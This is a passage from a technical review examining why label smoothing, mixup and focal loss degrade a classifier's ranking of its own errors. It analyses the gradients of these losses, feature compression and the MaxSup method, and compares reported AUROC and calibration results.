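*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) comes closest to a null result for label smoothing. It measured the correlation between a model's uncertainty and human annotators' disagreement across items, which was 0.487 with ordinary labels and between 0.446 and 0.489 at every smoothing strength tested. Label smoothing therefore largely preserved the order of uncertainty. At ε = 0.2, it did bring the predicted probabilities closer to the distribution of human answers, reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence from 0.226 to 0.175.

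This result is compatible with the image experiments because disagreement between annotators differs from model error, and a model can be wrong about an item that every annotator finds obvious. A correlation over all items can also stay steady while a few errors move to the top of the ranking, where errors matter most under a strict limit on risk. The result does show that label smoothing can preserve some orderings of uncertainty.

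*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) reports that mixup barely changed how well a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 rejected both its own errors and images from classes it had never seen. With the MSP as confidence, the score for this joint task (higher is better) was 67.4 after basic training and 67.9 after mixup when the unfamiliar images resembled the training data, and 57.0 and 58.0 when they were less similar. Mixup also raised accuracy from 77.3% to 78.5%. Higher accuracy or better detection of unfamiliar images could offset a slightly worse error ranking in the joint score, so the result is weak evidence that mixup is harmless. It is roughly consistent, however, with the small effects that Zhu and colleagues found on CIFAR-100.

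*MixPatch*, a 2022 paper on classifying microscope images of tissue, trained five networks with each of several methods. Label smoothing brought no advantage over the baseline. It pushed many predicted probabilities into the range from 0.85 to 0.95, even for very clear cases, and worsened the expected calibration error.

Such crowding could make doubtful slides harder to pick out, but the paper doesn't show whether it did. Its AUROC appears to measure how well the network separates the diagnostic classes, not how well it separates correct predictions from errors. A network could tell diseased tissue from healthy tissue very well and still be poor at flagging its own mistakes. Because both measures are called AUROC, papers on medical classifiers are easy to misread as evidence about rejection.

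Most of the evidence of harm comes from natural photographs and street scenes, where it is strong for label smoothing. There is too little evidence from large language models and medical images to say whether the effect there is large, small or absent.

### Size and consistency by method

The table shows the main comparisons. AUROC changes are in percentage points. Each ratio is the method's excess AURC divided by the baseline's, so 1 means no change. The CIFAR-10 ratios come from the first study by Zhu and colleagues, which used six networks, and the CIFAR-100 ratios come from their later study, which used three.

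| | Label smoothing | Mixup | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairings with a lower AUROC (Singh and colleagues) | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Range of AUROC changes in those nine pairings | −20.3 to −0.9 | −6.5 to +0.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| AUROC change on ImageNet, ResNet-50 | −1.6 | −0.3 | −1.6 |
| Excess AURC ratio, CIFAR-10 | 1.76 to 3.99 | 1.05 to 1.68 | 1.05 to 1.48 |
| Excess AURC ratio, CIFAR-100 | 1.12 to 1.45 | 1.00 to 1.10 | 1.00 to 1.08 |
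| Cases with little or no harm | Weaker effect on tabular data | ResNet-50 and DenseNet on CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100; ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 |
| Harm grows with strength | Yes, on ImageNet and Cityscapes | Not tested in these studies | Not tested in these studies |

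## Explanation one: lower confidence brings right and wrong predictions together

Label smoothing, mixup and focal loss all lower a classifier's confidence, and this is the simplest explanation for the worse ranking. An overconfident network scores most of its correct predictions close to 1 and at least some of its errors noticeably lower. If training pushes every score down, the correct predictions move into the range where the errors already are, and a threshold separates the two groups less well. Singh and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both give roughly this explanation. It fits what they observed, but lowering the scores doesn't by itself change the order of the predictions.

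### The pull towards equal probabilities

The argument of Singh and colleagues rests on the form of the label-smoothing loss, which splits into two parts:

$$\text{loss} = (1-\varepsilon)\,(-\ln q) + \varepsilon\left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p_k\right)$$

The first part is ordinary cross-entropy. The bracket in the second part is smallest when all $K$ classes have the same probability, $1/K$. With three classes it is 1.10 for equal probabilities, 1.84 for the cat prediction used earlier (0.844, 0.114 and 0.042), and 4.61 for a very confident prediction of 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001. The true label doesn't appear in this bracket, so a confident prediction incurs the same penalty whether it is right or wrong. (Singh and colleagues print the term with its sign reversed, which would reward extreme probabilities, but their conclusion needs the version above.)

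Singh and colleagues extend the reasoning to focal loss and to an entropy penalty, a training term that rewards spread-out probabilities. In their view, these methods only move probability from the winning class to the others. At the extreme, every prediction would have the same score, which would make the score useless for rejection. Real networks stop far short of this, but they expect any move in that direction to mix correct and incorrect predictions.

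Zhu and colleagues found that the confidence scores of a ResNet110's correct and incorrect predictions on CIFAR-10 overlapped more after label smoothing than after ordinary training. The average confidence of correct predictions during training was also clearly lower with the calibration methods. Mixup and label smoothing improved the network's overall ECE but worsened the ECE of its correct predictions. The worse ECE reflects the same drop in confidence, because correct predictions have 100% accuracy by definition, which makes their ECE equal to 1 minus their average confidence.

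They attribute this to the different aims of calibration and rejection. For good calibration, a group of predictions with 80% confidence should contain one error for every four correct answers, but for good rejection it should contain no errors. Penalizing confidence on every input helps calibration but, they argue, erases information about how hard each input is.

The histograms confirm that the harm occurred but don't explain it, because more overlap between the two sets of scores is just another description of a worse ranking. Zhu and colleagues think the conflict can be avoided. A training method they propose in the same paper cut the ResNet110's ECE from 4.1% to 0.5% and raised its AUROC from 90.8 to 93.8.

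### An equation that mixes up two kinds of accuracy

Singh and colleagues tried to put the link between calibration and ranking on a mathematical footing. Their derivation assumes that the network is overconfident in every bin. The absolute values in the ECE formula can then go, and the sum over bins collapses to

$$\text{ECE} = \text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

This step is correct if the assumption holds, as it did reasonably well for their baselines. Average confidence was at least as high as accuracy in 80 of 100 bins on ImageNet, 86 on CUB-200, 94 on STL-10 and 95 on CIFAR-100. The assumption failed for the small transformers tested in an appendix, which were underconfident in most bins. It also fails for any network that label smoothing, mixup or focal loss has made underconfident, so it is least reliable for the networks the theory is about.

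The next step is the faulty one. Singh and colleagues replace accuracy with an expression that contains AUROC, taken from earlier work on two-class problems. Writing $r$ for the classifier's error rate, the expression is

$$\frac{1}{2} + r(1-r)(2\,\text{AUROC}-1)$$

The expression is the average accuracy, over all thresholds, of the decision to accept or reject a prediction. The two "classes" are correct predictions and errors, and a decision is right if it accepts a correct prediction or rejects an error. Suppose a classifier makes two errors in ten predictions and ranks both below all the correct ones. If the system accepts the top five, it accepts five correct predictions and rejects both errors, but it also rejects three correct predictions, so 70% of its decisions are right. If it accepts the top eight, all of them are right. The classifier's own accuracy is 80% in both cases, because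 moving the threshold doesn't change which class it predicts.

The two quantities usually differ greatly. The expression can never exceed 0.75, so it can't stand in for the accuracy of a network that gets more than three quarters of its inputs right. For the baseline ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, which has an accuracy of 95.65% and an AUROC of 0.938, the expression gives 0.536. Substituting that value into the equation implies an ECE of about 0.447, whereas the measured ECE was 0.027.

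Changing the constants would not help, as a small example shows. Model A, from the earlier table, gave its eight correct predictions a confidence of 0.99 and its two errors 0.92, for an ECE of 0.176 and an AUROC of 1. Suppose the two errors swap scores with two of the correct predictions. The average confidence stays at 0.976 and the accuracy at 0.8, and all the scores are still in the same overconfident bin, so the ECE remains 0.176. But the AUROC drops to 0.375. When the overconfidence assumption holds, ECE depends only on average confidence and accuracy, so it does not constrain the ranking.

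Singh and colleagues also used the equation to explain why methods that improve the ranking sometimes improve calibration. They tested ConfidNet, which adds a branch to a trained network to estimate how reliable each prediction is. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the ECE from 5.4% to 4.1%, but the AUROC rose only from 92.50 to 92.55. Even if the equation were right, that change in AUROC would account for less than a hundredth of the improvement in ECE. On CIFAR-100 the AUROC rose by 0.8 points and the ECE fell from 19.1% to 14.0%. According to the equation, nearly all of that fall would again come from lower average confidence.

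Their AUROC measurements don't depend on the equation, which was meant to explain them. Without it, the explanation rests only on the pull towards equal probabilities.

### Lower scores in the same order

A strictly increasing function such as halving can lower all the scores and bring them closer together without changing how the inputs rank. Temperature scaling, which is nearly such a function, did far less harm than label smoothing. Rabanser and Papernot find that recalibration meaningfully improves the ranking only when it uses each input's features as well as its score.

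Label smoothing would itself act like a harmless rescaling if the network had unlimited data. Averaged over many examples of the same input, the smoothed label for class $k$ is $(1-\varepsilon)P(k \mid x) + \varepsilon/K$, where $P(k \mid x)$ is the true probability of the class. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's output matches this average, so the ideal MSP is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\max_k P(k \mid x) + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

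This increases with the true probability of the top class, so it ranks inputs exactly as Chow's rule requires. With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the strength Singh and colleagues used on CIFAR, true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.860 and 0.575, so the gap shrinks only from 0.30 to 0.285. Because this change is small and preserves the order, it can't explain why a random error came to outrank a random correct answer four times as often.

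Crowding alone therefore doesn't explain worse ranking, but crowding combined with noise might. A network's score for an input depends partly on random factors such as its starting weights and the order of the training examples. If a training method shrinks the typical gap between the scores of correct predictions and errors but leaves this random scatter unchanged, errors will outscore correct predictions more often. For two normally distributed groups of scores with the same standard deviation, the AUROC is 0.92 when their averages are two standard deviations apart and 0.76 when they are one apart. But if the scatter shrinks by the same factor as the gap, the AUROC stays at 0.92. Average confidence can fall in either case, so a drop in confidence doesn't show whether ranking got worse.

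Singh and colleagues also trained networks with the entropy penalty, which provides a partial test of this explanation. If lower confidence on all inputs were enough to damage the ranking, this penalty should damage it too. The table gives ECE and AUROC in percent for three of their comparisons.

| Network and data | Measure | Baseline | Entropy penalty | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | ECE | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
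| | AUROC | 92.1 | 92.8 | 73.6 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | ECE | 8.5 | 6.1 | 8.2 |
| | AUROC | 87.1 | 86.8 | 81.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | ECE | 3.4 | 2.0 | 5.9 |
| | AUROC | 86.8 | 86.4 | 85.1 |

In all three cases the entropy penalty improved calibration more than label smoothing did and left the ranking almost unchanged. In another case it did more harm, lowering the AUROC of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 by 2.6 points. The comparison is also imperfect because the penalty may have been weak, as Singh and colleagues suspect. We can't tell from ECE, since a network can have the same ECE whether it is slightly overconfident or slightly underconfident. Label smoothing may well have lowered the average confidence by more. Still, the table shows that training can improve calibration without much harm to ranking.

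A more promising version of the argument relies on real training data being limited. The data doesn't include the true probabilities. Each image usually has one label, and smoothing gives the labelled class the same target probability in every image. With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that target is 0.955 for both a sharp photograph of a cat and a blurred one that could be a dog. A network that fits these targets perfectly gives both photographs the same confidence. One-hot labels don't reflect the blur either, but no finite logits can fit them exactly, so the gap between the top logit and the others keeps growing, and it can grow faster on easy images than on hard ones. Ordinary training may therefore leave information about an image's difficulty in the size of its logits, which label smoothing would remove.

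This would explain how overfitting could increase the harm, as Singh and colleagues suspect, but it still doesn't explain why the harm is smaller on CIFAR-100.

### Compressed features

If label smoothing erases information about difficulty, the effect should be visible inside the network. The last layer before the logits computes a list of numbers for each input, called its features, and the logits are weighted sums of these features. Müller and colleagues, who recommended label smoothing for calibration in 2019, found that it draws the features of each class into a tight cluster. They also found that a network trained with label smoothing could be a worse teacher for a second network that learns from its output probabilities.

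In *MaxSup*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this compression on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. They computed the average distance between images of the same class. They also computed R², which compares the spread within classes with the spread of all images and is higher when classes are better separated. To test how much information useful for another task the features had kept, they trained only a linear classifier on top of them to recognize CIFAR-10 images. The comparison includes a penalty on the size of all the logits and their own method, MaxSup, which penalizes the top logit instead of the true class's logit.

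| Training | Within-class distance | R² | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.331 | 0.445 | 81.4% |
| Label smoothing | 0.254 | 0.461 | 74.6% |
| Logit penalty | 0.314 | 0.602 | 72.4% |
| MaxSup | 0.300 | 0.497 | 81.0% |

The distances and R² are for held-out images. Label smoothing reduced the distance within classes by 23%, and the lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 is good evidence that the features had lost something, though it is less clear what. R² rose only slightly, so the classes became barely tighter relative to the whole dataset. The logit penalty kept nearly all of the within-class distance but transferred worst of the four. MaxSup separated the classes more than label smoothing did and transferred almost as well as the baseline. Neither measure of compression reliably predicts even the transfer results, and recognizing new kinds of images is a different task from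 flagging one's own errors. In this comparison, Zhou and colleagues related the features to accuracy and transfer but did not measure how well the networks ranked their mistakes.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *OpenMix*, did connect compression with error ranking. They use a ratio they call feature space uniformity:

$$\text{uniformity} = \frac{\text{average distance between two inputs of the same class}}{\text{average distance between two class means}}$$

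A low ratio means compact classes that are far apart, which can help a network detect images from classes it has never seen. Misclassified images, however, belong to the known classes and already lie close to correctly classified ones. The argument is that in a very compact cluster, a misclassified image sits among correctly classified ones and receives equally high confidence.

The measurements were for Outlier Exposure, a method for detecting unfamiliar images. It adds a large set of unrelated pictures to the training data (300,000 in this case) and trains the network to give all classes equal probability on them. On CIFAR, Outlier Exposure lowered the ratio, lowered the confidence of correct predictions and generally worsened the error ranking. Zhu and colleagues describe its effect as similar to label smoothing's, since both use uniform targets, and cite the tight clusters as support.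 They computed the ratio for seven training methods, but not for label smoothing.

Outlier Exposure and label smoothing do most of their damage on different datasets, which weakens the analogy between them. Outlier Exposure lowered AUROC on CIFAR-10 by about 0.1 points for ResNet110 and WideResNet and by 1.7 points for DenseNet, while on CIFAR-100 it lowered AUROC by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the three networks. In the 2022 experiments of Zhu and colleagues on the same architectures, label smoothing lowered AUROC by about 8 to 9 points on CIFAR-10 and by no more than 2.2 on CIFAR-100. If a single mechanism caused both sets of losses, one would expect them to be largest on the same dataset.

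Another experiment in the OpenMix paper comes closer to label smoothing. Zhu and colleagues blended training images with unrelated pictures, much as mixup does, and tried two ways of labelling the unrelated part. One spread its share of the label evenly over the known classes, and the other assigned that share to an extra class meaning "none of these". With the even spread, the AUROC of ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.1 to 87.1. With the extra class, it rose to 92.1. The direction was the same for all three architectures on both CIFAR datasets. Both versions used the same kind of blended images, so the uniform part of the label must have caused the drop. This supports the suspicion that uniform targets are harmful, but it doesn't show that they do harm by compressing features, because the even-spread version is also missing from the seven methods whose ratio Zhu and colleagues computed.

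The ratio has two more problems as an explanation. First, Zhu and colleagues argue that spreading features out too much also worsens the ranking, so the best value lies somewhere in the middle. That may be true, but it means a poor ranking is compatible with a low ratio or a high one, and the hypothesis is hard to refute unless someone states the best value in advance. The second problem also applied to crowding. If every image moves halfway towards the centre of its cluster, the images that were furthest out are still furthest out. A score that accounts for the new scale can still identify a blurred cat on the edge of the dog cluster as an unusual "dog". Compression destroys the order only if it pulls misplaced images in more than the others, and the average distance within a class doesn't measure this.

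A direct test would train the same network at several smoothing strengths and measure the ratio and the AUROC each time, computing distances separately for correct and misclassified images. An indirect test is to apply logit normalization to a trained network. The logits are computed from the features, so no confidence score based on the logits can recover information missing from the features. If normalization restores part of the ranking, label smoothing had not erased that part from the features.

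## Explanation two: label smoothing holds down the top logit most when the model is right

Xia and colleagues analyzed the gradients of the label-smoothing loss and found that, compared with ordinary cross-entropy, label smoothing adds a downward push on the top logit. This push is strongest for the inputs that the network is most likely to classify correctly, so correct predictions lose more confidence than errors do. Explaining the worse ranking requires a difference of this kind, because a penalty that lowers every score by the same rule can leave the order of the predictions unchanged.

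### The gradient on each logit

The gradient of the loss with respect to a logit measures how fast the loss rises as that logit rises. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, so a positive gradient pushes the logit down and a negative one pushes it up.

Suppose that the true probability of class $k$ for an input $x$ is $P(k \mid x)$. Averaged over the labels the input could have, the cross-entropy loss is $-\sum_k P(k \mid x)\ln p_k$. The softmax formula gives $\ln p_k = z_k - \ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the true probabilities add up to 1, so the loss becomes

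$$L_{\text{CE}} = \ln\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j} - \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(k \mid x)\,z_k$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k$, so the gradient is the network's probability minus the true one:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - P(k \mid x)$$

Label smoothing replaces the true probability with $(1-\varepsilon)P(k \mid x) + \varepsilon/K$, and the gradient becomes

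$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{LS}}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - (1-\varepsilon)P(k \mid x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

Subtracting the first gradient from the second leaves the part that label smoothing adds, the suppression gradient:

$$\varepsilon P(k \mid x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

The top logit belongs to the predicted class, and the true probability of that class is the chance that the prediction is right, $1 - P_{\text{error}}$. At the top logit, the suppression gradient is therefore

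$$\varepsilon(1 - P_{\text{error}}) - \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this comes to 0.0949 for an input with a 5% chance of error and 0.0399 for one with a 60% chance, so the push on the safer prediction is more than twice as strong. The push depends on the true chance of error, not on the network's confidence, so two inputs with the same MSP can get very different pushes.

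A real training example has a one-hot label, so the suppression gradient at the top logit can take only two values. It is $\varepsilon - \varepsilon/K$, or 0.0999, when the prediction is correct and $-\varepsilon/K$, or −0.0001, when it is wrong. The negative value pushes the logit up very slightly. Averaged over many similar examples, 5% of them misclassified, the gradient is again 0.0949.

Label smoothing holds down the logit of the labeled class, which is the top logit only when the network is right. When the network misclassifies an example, the push of 0.0999 acts on the true class's logit rather than the top one.

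### Why a perfect fit would do no harm

This difference doesn't yet explain the damage. A network that fitted the smoothed targets exactly would still rank its predictions correctly, because those targets keep the true order. Xia and colleagues conclude that the damage must come from inputs the network fits badly.

Suppose a clear photograph and a doubtful one both have an MSP of 0.9, but the prediction has a 5% chance of being wrong for the clear one and a 60% chance for the doubtful one. The table gives the gradient on the top logit for each, again with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes.

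| | Clear photograph | Doubtful photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy gradient | −0.0500 | 0.5000 |
| Suppression gradient | 0.0949 | 0.0399 |
| Label-smoothing gradient | 0.0449 | 0.5399 |

Label smoothing adds more to the clear photograph's gradient, but the total gradient still pushes the doubtful photograph's top logit down about twelve times as hard. The two totals differ by 0.495, compared with 0.55 under cross-entropy. For any two inputs with the same MSP, label smoothing multiplies this difference by exactly $1-\varepsilon$. The difference that separates good predictions from bad ones is therefore a tenth smaller here, but it never reverses. If training can adjust both photographs' logits freely, their MSPs settle where the gradients are zero, at 0.855 for the clear photograph and 0.360 for the doubtful one, which is the right order.

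Label smoothing can reverse the order if something stops the network from correcting its confidence on the doubtful photograph. Suppose that photograph's MSP stays at 0.9 under both losses. The clear photograph ranks higher under cross-entropy, where its MSP settles at 0.95, but lower under label smoothing, where it settles at 0.855.

This example assumes that label smoothing lowers the doubtful photograph's score less than it lowers the scores of easy photographs. But the doubtful photograph might score high because it resembles many easy ones, in which case its score could fall along with theirs and the order would stay the same. The explanation therefore holds only if, in the trained network, label smoothing lowers the top logit less for errors than for correct predictions, and the gradient formula alone can't show that it does.

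### Top logits at equal confidence

A gradient only describes the direction of a training step, so Xia and colleagues tested whether the uneven push affects trained networks. They compared the top logits of correct predictions and errors that had the same MSP. The errors had higher top logits in networks trained with label smoothing, but not in networks trained with cross-entropy. This is what one would expect if label smoothing had held down the top logits of correct predictions more. If errors tended to have higher top logits at a given MSP regardless of the training loss, the pattern would have appeared in the cross-entropy networks as well.

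Two predictions can have the same MSP and different top logits because the MSP doesn't record how the remaining probability is spread. Suppose two predictions on ImageNet both have an MSP of 0.9. The first spreads the other 0.1 evenly over 999 classes, and its top logit is 9.1 above the average logit. The second gives 0.09 to a single rival and spreads 0.01 over the other 998 classes. Its top logit is 11.4 above the average, because almost all the other classes are now much less probable. In general,

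$$z_{\text{top}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k = \ln(\text{MSP}) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p_k$$

Heights above the average are the natural ones to compare, since adding a constant to every logit changes no probability.

This pattern means that the logits of a smoothed network contain information about errors that the MSP leaves out. Of two predictions with an MSP of 0.9, the one with the higher top logit is more likely to be wrong. Logit normalization can use this information.

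However, the comparison holds the MSP fixed, so it can't measure how many errors have a high MSP, which determines the ranking. A network could show the same pattern at every MSP value and still rank its errors well by MSP.

The pattern also can't account for all the harm. With only two classes, the MSP determines the gap between the logits, and the top logit is always half that gap above their average. Correct predictions and errors with the same MSP therefore have the same top logit relative to the average. Yet label smoothing worsened the AURC on three two-class datasets, covering bank marketing, an online shop and film reviews. Holding down the top logit unevenly may still have done harm there, but it can't have produced this pattern.

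### Sketches among photographs

If the harm comes from inputs the network fits badly, it should be severe on images unlike those in the training data. Xia and colleagues tested this with ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white drawings of the same 1,000 classes. A network trained on photographs misclassifies many of these drawings because they lack the colour and texture it has learned to use.

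They pooled the sketches with ordinary ImageNet photographs and accepted only the 10% of images each network was most confident about. A threshold this strict is meant to exclude nearly all errors. With a good confidence score, the accepted images would be mostly photographs, along with a few sketches that the network recognizes easily. The network trained with cross-entropy misclassified 6.4% of the sketches it accepted, and the one trained with label smoothing at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ misclassified 27.4%.

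This result is more worrying in practice than the losses on photographs alone, because a deployed classifier will encounter unusual inputs and one purpose of rejection is to catch them. However, the smoothing strength of 0.3 is three times the usual value, so a typical smoothed network may do less badly.

The test is less direct evidence for the mechanism. The networks never saw a sketch during training, so no suppression gradient acted on one, and the effect must have carried over from something they learned from photographs. They may have learned to hold down the top logit when they detect features that usually accompany a correct prediction, such as fur of the right colour and texture. The top logit would then be suppressed much less on a sketch without those features. That would fit the result, but so would other accounts in which label smoothing makes a network less sensitive to unfamiliar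 inputs.

Under milder changes in the data, there is no sign that the harm grows with the error rate. Singh and colleagues tested their VGG-16 networks, trained on CIFAR-10, on the original test images and two newer sets.

| Test set | Baseline accuracy | Baseline AUROC | AUROC with label smoothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 90.9 | 76.0 | −14.9 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 85.9% | 86.2 | 77.4 | −8.8 |
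| CIFAR-10.2 | 80.6% | 83.4 | 74.1 | −9.3 |

The baseline made about three times as many errors on CIFAR-10.2 as on CIFAR-10, but the AUROC lost to label smoothing did not increase. The loss may not have shrunk either, because the smoothed networks' AUROC on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 4.3 points across three runs. Singh and colleagues ranked each test set separately, so they could not have detected wrong answers on unfamiliar images ranking above correct answers on familiar ones, which the sketch test was designed to detect.

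### Poor fit or overfitting

The CIFAR-10 results are a more serious problem for the gradient argument. The suppression gradient can differ between right and wrong predictions only if the network makes wrong predictions during training. The baseline networks of Singh and colleagues misclassified almost none of the training images on CIFAR-10 but more than a fifth of those on ImageNet. If errors on the training images caused the harm, it should have been far greater on ImageNet, but it was greater on CIFAR-10.

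Late in training on CIFAR-10, nearly every prediction is correct, so label smoothing adds the same push to almost every top logit, whether the photograph is sharp or blurred. The push is $\varepsilon - \varepsilon/K$, which is 0.045 at the smoothing strength Singh and colleagues used.

The uneven push could still shape what the network learns early in training, when it makes many mistakes. But training continues long after those mistakes have gone, and the later steps could undo the effect. The final training accuracies can't show whether the effect lasts.

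Another reply is that the argument that a perfect fit would be harmless concerns fitting the true probabilities, not the training labels. A network that memorizes the label of a blurred image may still be badly wrong about the chance of error on similar new images, so the argument doesn't apply to a heavily overfitted network. This reply shows why harm is possible on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't show that the suppression gradient causes it, because the gradient acts through the training labels, and the network already predicts almost all of them correctly.

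Explaining the results so far seems to require two mechanisms, or one that no one has yet described well. When a network can't fit its training data, as on ImageNet, the uneven push on the top logit is a plausible cause. When it can, the loss of information about difficulty is more plausible, because label smoothing then gives easy and hard images the same finite target. Xia and colleagues found a weaker effect on two easily fitted tables of customer data, which supports the first mechanism, while the CIFAR-10 results support the second. None of these comparisons is decisive, because the datasets also differ in size, number of classes and kind of input.

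A cleaner experiment would train one architecture on subsets of different sizes from the same dataset, with and without label smoothing, and record training accuracy and AUROC throughout. If the harm appeared while the network was still making many training errors, that would support the gradient argument. If it appeared only after the network had memorized the labels, overfitting would be the better explanation.

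The gradient argument also predicts that a negative $\varepsilon$ would help, because it would push top logits up most where the network is likely to be right. Xia and colleagues tried to test this but did not succeed. With a negative $\varepsilon$, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the true class's logit and the others widens, so it has no minimum and the logits can grow without limit.

### MaxSup: penalizing the top logit instead

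Zhou and colleagues, whose measurements of compressed features appeared in the previous section, arrived at the same asymmetry by a different route and designed a training method to remove it. They start by writing the label-smoothing loss as ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty:

$$L_{\text{LS}} = -\ln q + \varepsilon\left(z_{\text{true}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k\right)$$

The gradient of this penalty is the one-hot suppression gradient. The penalty holds down $z_{\text{true}}$, which is the top logit when the prediction is correct and the logit that should rise when the prediction is wrong.

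Zhou and colleagues split the penalty into two parts, according to whether the other logits are below or above the true class's logit:

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{K}\sum_{z_m < z_{\text{true}}}(z_{\text{true}} - z_m) \;+\; \frac{\varepsilon}{K}\sum_{z_n > z_{\text{true}}}(z_{\text{true}} - z_n)$$

They call the first sum regularization, because it discourages large gaps between the true class and the classes below it. They call the second error amplification, because its terms are negative, so the loss falls as the wrong classes move further above the true one. When the prediction is correct, the second sum is empty.

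MaxSup, short for Max Suppression, changes one symbol in the penalty. It replaces the true class's logit with the top logit:

$$L_{\text{MaxSup}} = -\ln q + \varepsilon\left(z_{\text{top}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k\right)$$

For a correct prediction, the two losses are identical. For an error, MaxSup lowers the logit of the wrong class the network chose. In the earlier example, the logits are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. If the picture shows a dog and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the gradients are as follows.

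| Logit | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | MaxSup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (predicted) | 0.844 | 0.810 | 0.910 |
| Dog (true class) | −0.886 | −0.819 | −0.919 |
| Fox | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

All three losses push the cat logit down and the dog logit up. Label smoothing pushes less hard than cross-entropy, and MaxSup pushes harder. The name "error amplification" is therefore misleading if it suggests that label smoothing makes the network more confident in this mistake, because label smoothing only slows the correction.

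The split is also less informative than it looks. Suppose the true class on ImageNet has the second-largest logit, a common kind of near miss. The supposedly harmless regularization part contributes 0.0998 of the 0.0999 downward push on that logit, because 998 classes have smaller logits. The error-amplification part contributes only 0.0001.

Zhou and colleagues tested each part separately by training a small vision transformer on ImageNet, without mixup.

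| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.21% |
| Label smoothing | 75.91% |
| Regularization part only | 75.98% |
| Error-amplification part only | 73.63% |
| MaxSup | 76.12% |

They conclude that all the benefit of label smoothing comes from the regularization part and that the error-amplification part is harmful. But removing the error-amplification part improved accuracy by only 0.07 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.26 in their repeated runs with this architecture. The low accuracy from training with that part alone is also hard to interpret, because they changed its weight for the test, dividing the sum by the number of logits above the true one instead of by the number of classes. For the near miss above, this makes the term 1,000 times as strong as in label smoothing.

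The argument of Xia and colleagues gives a better reason to expect MaxSup to protect the ranking. The push that MaxSup adds to the top logit is always $\varepsilon - \varepsilon/K$, whatever the chance of error. In the example of the two photographs, fitting the MaxSup loss exactly would lower the MSPs from 0.95 and 0.40 to 0.850 and 0.300, provided no rival class comes close to the top one. The gap between them stays at 0.55, whereas label smoothing shrinks it to 0.495. If label smoothing harms the ranking because its push is uneven, MaxSup should do less harm.

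MaxSup has a theoretical drawback, however. When the true probabilities of the two most likely classes differ by less than $\varepsilon$, its loss is lowest when the network gives both classes the same probability. If these probabilities are 0.40 and 0.35 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, both outputs are about 0.325, so they no longer show which class is more likely. Such small differences are rare on most image benchmarks, and MaxSup improved accuracy in practice. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy was 76.4% for the baseline, 76.9% with label smoothing and 77.7% with MaxSup, which added almost no training time.

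Zhou and colleagues did not measure error ranking in the MaxSup paper, which reports accuracy, transfer to other tasks, the spread of the features and some calibration results, but no AUROC or AURC. This is surprising because their conference slides list overconfidence on misclassified inputs as the first problem to fix and cite Zhu and colleagues on detecting such inputs. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of artificially corrupted images, MaxSup had a slightly lower ECE than label smoothing (0.145 against 0.158) but a worse average log loss (1.77 against 1.48), and neither metric measures where the errors fall in the ranking.

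Theoretical work on the end of training doesn't fill the gap either. *Cross Entropy Versus Label Smoothing* (Guo, Ross and colleagues, 2025) derives exact formulas for the best possible solutions under the two losses, using a simplified model in which training can freely choose every example's features. Such a model can fit all its training labels, so it leaves out the poorly fitted inputs that Xia and colleagues' argument depends on.

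Zhou and colleagues discuss that argument and object that normalizing the logits after training addresses overconfidence but leaves the compressed features unchanged. That is a fair point about transfer to other tasks, but for rejection we need to compare the AUROC of a MaxSup network with that of a smoothed network with normalized logits, and they don't report that comparison.

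## How mixup and focal loss can disturb the ranking

The suppression gradient comes from the uniform part of a smoothed label, and neither focal loss nor mixup uses such a label. Focal loss keeps the one-hot labels and changes how much each example counts. Mixup splits the label between two classes and blends the images in the same proportion, so it softens a label only when it also changes the image. A known formula shows that focal loss can make the MSP rank inputs in the wrong order even when the network fits the loss perfectly, though the effect is probably modest. The explanations for mixup are still conjectures with indirect support.

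### Focal loss rescales the gradient

For a training example with a one-hot label $y$, the gradient of focal loss on each logit is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by a factor $w$. This factor depends only on $q$, the probability the network gives to the true class:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{focal}}}{\partial z_k} = w(q)\,(p_k - y_k), \qquad w(q) = (1-q)^{\gamma} - \gamma\,q\,(1-q)^{\gamma-1}\ln q$$

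With $\gamma = 2$, the factor is 1.22 at $q = 0.1$, 0.60 at $q = 0.5$ and 0.03 at $q = 0.9$. It is always positive, so focal loss keeps pushing the true class's logit up however confident the network is. Label smoothing with ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, by contrast, pushes that logit back down once $q$ passes 0.955.

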